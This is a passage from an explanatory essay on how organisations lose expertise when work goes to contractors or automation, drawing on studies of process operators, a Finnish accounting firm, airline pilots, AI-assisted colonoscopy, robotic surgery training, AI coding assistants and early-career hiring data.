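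The governments were probably able to take the work back because local services lack most of the obstacles in the industrial cases. The work has to be done locally, since a contractor can't move water pipes or bus routes abroad. The people who do it usually live nearby and may be willing to change employers. Neighbouring towns often run the same service themselves and have no reason to keep their methods secret. Some governments also mix public and private provision, and Warner and Hefetz point out that this lets them take over if a contract fails.

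The surveys probably make bringing work back look easier than it is, because they count the governments that took services back but not those that wanted to and couldn't. They also record who provides a service, but not how well the new staff do it. A city that takes back its rubbish collection can hire the drivers who did the same rounds for the contractor, but a company that wants to separate dysprosium outside China may not find anyone experienced who is free to help.

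## Do skilled people lose their skill when a machine takes over the task?

When a company hands a task to a machine rather than a contractor, it may be left with nobody who does the task every day. The skilled workers often stay on to supervise, but they cannot always take over again if the machine fails or the company withdraws it, although managers tend to assume they can. Experienced people seem to keep practised hand movements fairly well but lose some of the thinking that goes with them, and they may not notice the loss while the machine is working.

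A person who has lost a skill might do the work correctly but more slowly, make more mistakes, or be unable to do it without relearning it. A company can budget for slow work, and inability usually becomes obvious once someone has to try. Extra mistakes can be more dangerous because the company may not know about them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem in process industries, where an automatic system keeps a plant running steadily while an operator watches it. Bainbridge argued that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then gets little practice at controlling the plant and has to do so only when it is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than normal running.

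An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge thought that judging the size and timing of an adjustment was especially likely to suffer without practice. A former expert who has only been watching may therefore make the output swing, and be unable to tell whether the original fault or a clumsy correction is the cause. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used.

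Operators who suddenly take over from a machine also lack a feel for what the process is doing, so they must act on very little information. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. An expert who had forgotten nothing would have the same difficulty in a sudden takeover, so a bad takeover doesn't prove that a skill has faded.

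Bainbridge doubted that watching a machine do the task would keep anyone in practice. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display with proper attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log of the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her paper makes an argument but doesn't test how much operators forget. The research she cites on controlling a plant compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so it shows what skill an expert could lose, but not how much an expert loses after years of supervising a machine. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She used this example to show how much the operators valued their skill, but running the process manually presumably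 also kept them in better practice than their managers intended.

### An accounting firm switches off its software

The closest match to a restart is a Finnish company that removed a piece of software, so its staff had to do the work themselves again. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) calls the company by a pseudonym, AccComp. It had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its offices did the accounts for other businesses. The researchers arrived in late 2016 to ask how accountants felt about automation in general. They unexpectedly found that some of the accountants were struggling with a task that the software had done for them until the year before.

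The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, which a business uses for years. The business writes off part of their cost each year as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return. Someone has to track the difference, because it builds up from year to year and is hard to trace later. The law and the tax office require the figures to match in certain ways but give little practical advice on how, so accountants learned much of the work by doing it.

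*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer study of the same firm, reports that AccComp bought specialised software for this in 2008 and used it for seven years. (The 2018 paper gives the period as more than a decade, but seven years fits the dates in the 2023 paper.) Accountants entered each asset's cost and depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures and produced reports laid out like the tax office's forms. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant recalled simply copying and pasting.

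The managers' one precaution was to appoint a "key user", who took outside courses and taught the other accountants what they had learned. But the company only encouraged the others to attend outside training, and nobody tested whether they could still do the work.

In 2015 the company decided to put all its accounting on one general system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants listed what they wanted the new system to include, but the list was incomplete because they didn't know everything the old software did. The company left out a function that allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, apparently because it considered this a luxury. Nobody then did the allocation by hand, because nobody realised it needed doing. According to the 2023 account, clients and the tax office began to ask some months later why the balance sheets didn't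 match, but an accountant interviewed for the earlier paper remembered the problem taking a year to notice.

The key user had disliked the decision and left soon after it. AccComp had to hire consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the missing differences in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. One accountant believed the company would otherwise have faced sanctions.

The missing allocation resembles the impurity in Fogbank because in both cases the people in charge did not know that their process depended on it. But the Fogbank team had nobody to ask, while the software supplier knew exactly what its program did and was willing to sell that knowledge.

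All three kinds of loss show up at AccComp. Some accountants could not handle the harder cases until they had relearned the rules, and the office produced wrong balance sheets without knowing it. The work also became much slower. One accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets. But this slowness is poor evidence of lost skill, because the work had always taken a long time by hand, which was why the company had bought the software.

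### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A quick remedy relieves a problem but weakens the slower remedy that would have cured it. For example, someone who is always tired can drink more coffee and so put off getting more sleep.

At AccComp the work was tedious and complicated. An accountant could make it easier by doing it attentively until they became good at it, but handing it to the software brought relief at once. The software rarely made mistakes, so the accountants came to trust it and stopped paying attention to how it arrived at its figures. They also made less effort to keep up with tax law, and one recalled not paying attention in training sessions because the software would handle any changes. They sent its reports to the tax office without checking them, though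 they remained legally responsible for their contents.

As the accountants' skill declined, doing the work by hand would have become harder, which gave them even more reason to rely on the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a second vicious circle involving the managers. The software saved time and the results looked good, so the managers saw no need to insist on training. With less training, the accountants paid even less attention to how the work was done.

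The software's reliability also removed the warnings that might have interrupted these circles. Before 2008, the tax office often wrote to query errors, and answering the letters forced the accountants to think about the figures. Once the errors stopped, so did most of the letters. A program that made an occasional obvious mistake might have kept the accountants in better practice. The software had a function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened it. The researchers suggest that this function may have made people more willing to rely on the software, because they felt they could always look up the explanation later.

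This is a plausible account of how people could lose a skill without noticing, but the evidence for each step is thin. The researchers interviewed 16 people in 25 sessions, and only four of those people had experienced the loss themselves. They didn't test anyone's skill, and most of their evidence about the years with the software came from memories collected afterwards. The accountants also wanted the company to restore the automatic functions, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the manual work was. The wrong balance sheets are stronger evidence than the accountants' memories because outsiders noticed them.

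Not all of the four had lost a skill, either. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2018 that one accountant had never done the work by hand before the software arrived. Newcomers who never learn the work are a separate problem. The evidence from AccComp that experienced people forgot how to do it comes from two or three individuals.

Other research on office software is mixed. The 2018 paper cites studies in which auditors who had long used decision aids knew less about their subject. In another study it cites, companies' planning software did not deskill its users. In a third, staff knew less about the task but more about the software, and performed well as a result. The researchers suggest that some studies find no loss of skill because the software is still running and hides it. This may be right, but the same explanation could excuse any study that failed to find a loss. The only way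 to check is to take the software away and see how people manage.

### How the accountants got the work back

The accountants could still open past client records in the old software, so they started by comparing its figures with their own and copying its tax forms into Excel to work out how it had calculated them. This solved some of the simpler cases. They also read the manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and worked through difficult cases together. The company ran workshops and sent them on courses at the chamber of commerce, and this time it made attendance compulsory. For the hardest cases it paid the supplier's consultants. The accountants wrote their own manuals as they went along, partly to train new staff.

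By the middle of 2017, about two years after the company withdrew the software, the staff's skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no figure for what this had cost. The team leader was frustrated by the loss of the software but thought a return to basics had done the staff some good, because they were now more likely to question a figure that looked wrong. But he didn't want to keep doing the work by hand, because it used up almost all the profit. The company later tried to automate the more repetitive parts again, this time making sure the team understood the rest.

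AccComp recovered in favourable conditions. The tax rules and the software's method were explicit knowledge, even if nobody in the office had been using it, and an outside firm could explain both. The head of the office was very good at fixed-asset accounting and had been surprised to learn that her staff were not. There were also several months in which to correct mistakes, much more time than a pilot has when automatic systems fail.

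### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Psychologists studied forgetting in pilots long before cockpits became highly automated. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where they were and recognising that something was wrong.

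Modern airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots managed without this help. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full flight simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience.

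In one part of the experiment, the pilots sometimes used the autopilot, sometimes flew by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and sometimes flew by hand with only the basic instruments. Eleven of the 16 had said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two ever turned off the flight director as well.

The pilots hardly ever went off course. As they approached the airport area, they missed 8 per cent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, 23 per cent with the flight director and 15 per cent with only the basic instruments. These differences were not statistically significant, nor was the effect of how often a pilot had practised. The pilots did worse in the busy few minutes when they had to break off a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two kinds of hand-flying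 and 2 of 32 in the other.

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact but a little rusty. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected fine control of a process to fade without practice. But most of these pilots still got some practice, and because there were only 16 of them, a moderate decline could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers took away the computer that plans and follows the route. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do in training but none still practised. Of the 16 pilots, 15 could tune in a beacon and 15 could fly to it. But they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. When they missed altitudes while flying a programmed route by hand, the average error was less than 1,000 feet. An error of several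 thousand feet looks more like losing track of the plan than clumsy handling of the controls.

The researchers also secretly turned off the crew's warning system and then made instruments fail. In the hardest case they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Overall, pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigating and recognising failures than with flying by hand. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head was "flat-out intellectual work".

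An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something unrelated 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 per cent with the flight director and 7 per cent with only the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks, but mind-wandering was not associated with how accurately they flew by hand. This fits what happened at AccComp, where the accountants supervised the software without thinking about what it was doing. However, the association doesn't show that mind-wandering caused pilots to lose skill, because those who pay less attention may have been weaker at navigation all along.

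The study's main limitation is that nobody tested the same pilots before they got used to automation, so it shows how well they could fly without it but not how much skill they had lost. The conditions were also harder than usual, because most of the pilots did not know the airport and the copilot, who was working with the researchers, was not allowed to offer advice. Even so, the pilots could still fly the aircraft without automation, though some made mistakes that could have been dangerous in a real flight.

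Crashes provide more dramatic evidence but are harder to interpret. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that automation had eroded pilots' skills and so contributed to fatal accidents, citing a 2017 study of the loss of Air France flight 447. But a crew that takes over suddenly also lacks the picture of the situation that Bainbridge described, so it might fail even if its skills were intact.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

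Doctors in Poland have provided the before-and-after measurement that the pilot study lacked. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with a higher rate prevent more cancers.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marked possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the system was switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations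 at each centre after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days when it was switched off, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

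Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. The doctors also could not save the AI for difficult cases, because it was switched on or off according to the date.

Even so, AI may not have caused the whole fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors might have missed growths because the extra examinations left them busy or tired. The true increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre. The study also had no comparison group of centres without AI during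 the same months, so some other change between autumn and winter could have contributed to the fall.

Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. Chance alone could have made the centres' results differ by several percentage points, because each had on average only about 200 of the earlier examinations and 160 of the later ones. The differences might instead mean that local conditions mattered more than the AI.

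It is also unclear how much the lower rate harmed patients. Budzyń and colleagues found no change in the average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, and no significant change in the number of cancers. The doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards, too few to show whether they were missing any.

If the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did nearly half of the later colonoscopies in the study without AI, so they still had plenty of practice. People with decades of experience probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark something and looked less carefully when it was off. The researchers describe the result as an effect on doctors' behaviour.

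The difference between carelessness and lost skill matters to anyone thinking of withdrawing an AI system, because doctors who have stopped looking carefully might recover within days if a colleague warned them, whereas doctors who have lost the ability would need retraining. A better test would follow the same doctors for longer, including after the AI was withdrawn, and compare them with doctors who never had it.

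The result could also affect how researchers measure the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both ways will exaggerate the benefit, because their unaided detection rate will have fallen.

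In the Polish study, as in the pilot experiment, performance got worse. But the doctors could still detect adenomas, and found them in more than a fifth of their patients.

### When an AI tool suddenly disappears

When a ban or an outage takes a tool away, a drop in output mostly shows how useful the tool was, so it is weak evidence that people have lost their skills. An accountant whose calculator breaks will work more slowly, even if she has always been good at mental arithmetic. To show that she had lost a skill, someone would need to know how well she did the same sums before she got the calculator.

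ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month in the spring of 2023 because of a dispute with the country's data protection authority. OpenAI had released it in November 2022, so even the keenest users had relied on it for only a few months. Some could also bypass the block or use another tool. Any fall in their work at that time would be weak evidence of what happens after seven years of reliance, as at AccComp.

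Outages are usually even harder to interpret. If a service is down for an afternoon, people can put the task off until later, so a lack of output doesn't show that they couldn't have done it without the service. If a company suspends only its newest model, many users can go back to an older one.

The AccComp case is more informative because the software was gone for good, the new system had nothing equivalent, and clients and the tax office checked the results. But there was no test of the accountants' skill from before 2008. The Polish centres had an earlier measurement of their doctors' skill, and they switched the AI off on certain days of the trial, so they could see how the doctors managed without it rather than wait for it to fail.

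## What happens when newcomers no longer learn the work?

An organisation can lose a skill even if everyone who has it stays in practice, because those people eventually retire and it may have stopped training new ones. Beginners usually learn a job by doing its simpler parts alongside someone who knows the rest, and machines can often take over those parts first. The experienced staff may then get more done than before, which makes the automation look like a success for years.

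Refresher training can help an expert who has grown rusty, but not someone who never learned the work. Fairly good evidence shows that beginners learn less when they do less of the work themselves, and economists have a plausible explanation for why employers might let this happen. The evidence that AI has already reduced the number of beginners is more disputed, and it is about jobs rather than skill.

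### Surgical trainees and the robot

In open surgery, a surgeon needs more than two hands, so a trainee holds tissue out of the way, does some of the stitching and gradually takes on harder parts. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and controls the camera and instruments alone, so the trainee has much less to do. Trainees can still position the robot and change its instruments at the bedside, but this does not teach them to operate from the console.

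Matt Beane, a management researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent more than two years studying how robotic surgery affected training. He watched hundreds of robotic and traditional operations at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), he reports that trainees learned well in open surgery through the approved method of taking a growing part in real operations, but that this method did not work well in robotic surgery. He told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

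Beane wrote in The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* that only a minority of trainees found effective alternatives. They specialised in robotic surgery early, and their general training suffered. They rehearsed away from real operations, even though their hospitals wanted more realistic practice. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although the rules required close expert supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning" because the trainees broke norms and policies and learned in relative isolation. It may have exposed patients to risk, and trainees who learn this way can't easily show the next group how they did it.

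Beane watched and interviewed people, so his evidence shows more about how trainees spent their time than about how well they could operate. Robotic surgery spread despite trainees' lack of practice. UC Santa Barbara cites an estimate of more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in the United States in 2017, 73 per cent more than in 2012. Surgeons who had already learned to operate by hand could retrain on the robot, which would hide a shortage of well-trained newcomers for some time.

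Hospitals can also set up practice for trainees. CU Anschutz's *Residents build robotic surgery skills* describes a class in which trainees who had already assisted at the bedside practised on the console, where mistakes did not matter. But such practice takes time and equipment, whereas in open surgery trainees got much of their practice by doing work the surgeon needed done anyway.

### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

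Beane's trainees had little to do because the surgeon didn't need them. A beginner with an AI assistant still has work to do, but can let the assistant do the part they would have learned from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) used a randomised experiment to test how this affects learning.

The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood the main ideas, could follow code and could find errors in it.

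The programmers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

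The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
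|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

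The programmers who asked the assistant about concepts learned about as much as those who had no AI, and took hardly any longer than those who had it write everything. This suggests that a company could let beginners use AI without giving up much learning. But the groups were tiny, and only access to AI was randomised. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better at learning anyway.

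The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would grow or close over months of work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer assistants that need less guidance, because composing a question made people think about the task. They did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

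It is also hard to keep beginners from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second, with stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record people's screens. An employer that sets aside some tasks for practice without AI may have the same trouble, especially if it judges its staff on speed.

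*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large study of customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised output most among novices and less skilled workers. The researchers thought the assistant was passing on what the best workers did. If so, AI could replace some of the contact with experts that beginners lose.

Higher output with an AI assistant doesn't show that someone has learned the work. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI let consultants without technical training do data science, but the improvement disappeared when they no longer had the AI. Evidence from education is harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than on supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing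 and how much they counted.

### How trainees paid for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a company has little reason to pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that companies used to get around this by having trainees do useful work while they learned. A law firm could charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, and so recover the cost of training before the lawyer left. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

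Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when training someone is still worthwhile. They assume that an apprentice has no money to pay the expert in advance and can't credibly promise to pay later, as Kellogg Insight's *Are apprentices an endangered species* explains. The apprentice can offer only work in return for training. The expert therefore has a reason to teach slowly, since a fully trained apprentice can leave.

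AI makes the apprentice's early work less valuable, because a machine can do it, but it may also make a fully trained person more productive. Garicano and Rayo combine these effects in the "expertise leverage ratio". A later version of their paper defines this as the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further improvements in AI may end it.

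A simplified calculation shows where the number comes from. Suppose an apprentice works without pay and can leave at any time to earn whatever her current knowledge is worth. She values income a year from now at a rate of i less than income today. She will stay only if her knowledge, measured by what she can produce, grows by at least i a year. If the training lasts T years, the expert must therefore start by teaching her enough to produce a share e^(−iT) of what a fully trained person produces. The expert keeps everything she produces until she leaves. If the expert discounts future income at the same rate, this is worth, in today's money,

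T × e^(−iT)

times the yearly output of a fully trained person. The expert does best by setting T to 1/i. At a rate of 10 per cent, this means ten years of training, with the apprentice starting at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of full output.

If AI can do the work of anyone below 37 per cent of the expert's level, training doesn't change, because the expert would have taught the apprentice that much at the start anyway. If AI can do the work of anyone below 50 per cent, the expert has to teach more before the apprentice is useful, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for her labour. Training shrinks to about seven years, and the expert earns 6 per cent less from it. If AI reaches 90 per cent, training lasts about a year and the expert earns roughly three-quarters less. Even a modest cost of taking on an apprentice could then make training her not worthwhile.

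### Learning from a worse teacher

Training can also suffer when there are as many junior jobs as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Each working expert needs several novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't do. As in Garicano and Rayo's model, novices' wages cannot fall below zero, and novices cannot borrow to pay for training because future skill cannot serve as collateral. More novices therefore want to work for the best experts than those experts will take.

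When machines take over more routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer need go to work for less skilled experts, some of whom could not previously afford to hire anyone. Total output rises at first, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are working. But the next generation learns from worse teachers on average, and passes on less in turn.

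Suppose ten novices would have learned from an expert with a skill level of 100. After automation, that expert takes only six, and the other four learn from someone with a skill level of 60. All ten still have jobs, but their average skill as experts will be 84 instead of 100.

Ide also describes how automation could have the opposite effect. If it saves experts enough time on supervision, they can take on more projects and more novices, so more people learn from the best experts. New kinds of work that need junior staff would also help. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but admits that nobody has tracked which experts the affected novices end up working for.

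Both models show what could happen if their assumptions hold, but neither measures an actual loss of skill. Some of the assumptions are stricter than real life. For example, many people borrow to pay for professional degrees, and governments subsidise apprenticeships. Novices in Ide's model learn everything from one expert, whereas real trainees can also learn from books, colleagues and perhaps AI.

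### Who pays for the missing experts?

An employer that automates its entry-level work saves on wages straight away. The loss comes years later, when there are fewer good experts, and most of it falls on other people. Those who would have been trained earn less, and every company that might have hired them has fewer people to choose from. The employer can hope to hire experts trained elsewhere, but if most employers do the same, there will be too few experts for all of them. Pisano and Shih described a similar problem with outsourcing, where each company's saving weakened the suppliers and workforce that its rivals also used.

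If trainees could pay for their places, an employer that cut places would lose that income and so have a reason to consider the harm from cutting them. In Ide's model, trainees can offer only routine work in return for training, and automation makes that work less valuable just as expert skill becomes more valuable.

An employer with no competitors can't hire people its rivals have trained. Y-12 had no rival training people to make Fogbank, so the government paid for the loss itself. Such an employer has good reason to keep training beginners even if the training loses money for years. But the manager who decides to stop the training may have left long before anyone notices the shortage of skilled workers.

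### Are there fewer beginners?

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The more exposed jobs therefore had about 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

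Employers were hiring fewer young workers, not cutting more of their jobs, which is what one would expect if companies were giving beginners' tasks to AI. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace what people learn from formal education than what they learn from experience. In their data, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge.

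They say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. In a related comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The fall shrank to 9 points when they adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. Part of it may therefore be due to a weaker job market for graduates, though AI may have weakened that market by doing work that graduates learn at university.

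The gap was also much smaller in a national survey from 2022 to 2024, at about 2 percentage points compared with 13 in the payroll data. The survey's gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. Large firms make up a larger share of the payroll sample than of the whole economy, so young people may have found work at smaller firms. In Ide's model, whether that does harm depends on who trains them there.

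European figures are just as mixed. The German research institute ifo found that the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 14 per cent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The researchers warned that population changes and longer education could have contributed. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the rate at which people started new jobs fell by about 11 per cent among young people and 13 per cent among those aged 30 to 49.

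### Remote work as another explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have been too quick to blame AI for the fall in the share of beginners among new hires, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often also the ones people can do from home. They used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The fall was more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

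The timing gives them some support. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see a decline before ChatGPT, but in their data it only cancelled out a pandemic boom in jobs exposed to AI. After November 2022, these jobs fell well below their earlier position and kept falling. Brynjolfsson's team also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring after they allowed for remote work. The two teams used different data and defined junior workers differently, and neither has settled the question.

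The cause matters less for the supply of future experts than for the debate about AI, because a beginner whom nobody hires learns nothing on the job either way. Remote work could also reduce learning among those who do get hired, because they see less of what experienced colleagues do. Collins's laser builders, for example, copied a short electrical lead without knowing that it mattered, which they could do only because they had been in a room with a working laser. The cause still matters for the remedy, since bringing staff back to the office would do little if AI had taken over their tasks.

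Unemployment figures show no sudden collapse in opportunities for graduates. In July 2026, Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* put the unemployment rate for American graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5 per cent, though the gap between them and older graduates seemed to be widening. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI, and argues that AI is therefore probably not the main cause. However, these figures can miss a loss of training, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed even though they aren't learning to program.

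### Fewer junior jobs are not yet lost expertise

The 19 per cent gap would not show that expertise had declined, even if AI caused all of it. A company that hires fewer beginners may train them better, or may previously have hired more than it needed to supply its future experts. Some of the tasks that beginners no longer do may have taught them little. It is also too early to see a shortage of senior experts, because people who were 22 in 2023 would not normally have reached that level by 2026.

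Researchers could measure the loss directly by comparing people who trained with AI to people who trained for the same number of years without it, on work that neither group could delegate to AI. They would also need to follow where beginners go when the best employers stop hiring them, as Ide recommends. Payroll records can't show whether anyone is teaching a young lawyer who has a job.

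## Why can a gradual hand-off look reversible until it no longer is?

A company that moves work to a contractor or a machine a little at a time makes many small decisions, each easy to undo, and can still end up unable to undo them all. It may never face a single large decision, such as closing a production line, which would probably prompt somebody to ask how it would reopen the line.

When a company hands over its work piece by piece, it may still have experts at each step who could take back the latest piece. But each transfer can also leave it with fewer experts, or give those who stay less practice. If managers check only whether they could undo the latest transfer, they can conclude every time that they could, even as the company loses the ability to take back all the work.

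A hypothetical office has ten tasks, each known by a different pair of employees. Every year it gives one task to a contractor and, as a precaution, keeps the pair who did it until the next year's hand-off. Each year the manager asks whether the office could take back the task it has just given away, and the answer is yes. After ten years the manager has heard yes ten times, but the office has only two employees left, who know only the last task. If the manager had asked about all the tasks given away so far, the answer would have been no in the second year.

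A hand-off is "irreversible" here once the remaining staff can no longer take the work back without relearning it, however easy or hard the relearning would be.

### When the premises are false

Sometimes the experts can't undo even the latest transfer. The process may have depended on something unrecorded that disappeared with the old equipment, or the machine may do so much more work than people ever did that the same staff could not keep up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. A company could be unable to return such work to people even if nobody had forgotten anything. But managers would discover this problem as soon as they asked whether the latest transfer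 could be undone, so it is less likely to surprise them.

Handing over tasks does not always wear away expertise. If a machine takes only the routine tasks, the experts may get more practice at the difficult ones. The company may train enough people to replace those who leave. Experts may also keep practising elsewhere, as Lockheed's staff did when they maintained aircraft they no longer built, or as refuse collectors do when a neighbouring town still runs its own service.

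A company that has handed off a process can recover the knowledge more easily if others still practice it. This protects an industry less well, because competitors have the same reason to hand off the work, as Pisano and Shih pointed out about outsourcing.

The conclusion also depends on managers looking only at the latest step. A manager who kept a list of every job the company had handed over, and of the people who could still do each one, would notice that there were fewer and fewer of them. A gradual hand-off helps this manager because it leaves time to act between steps.

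### Six people who know the job

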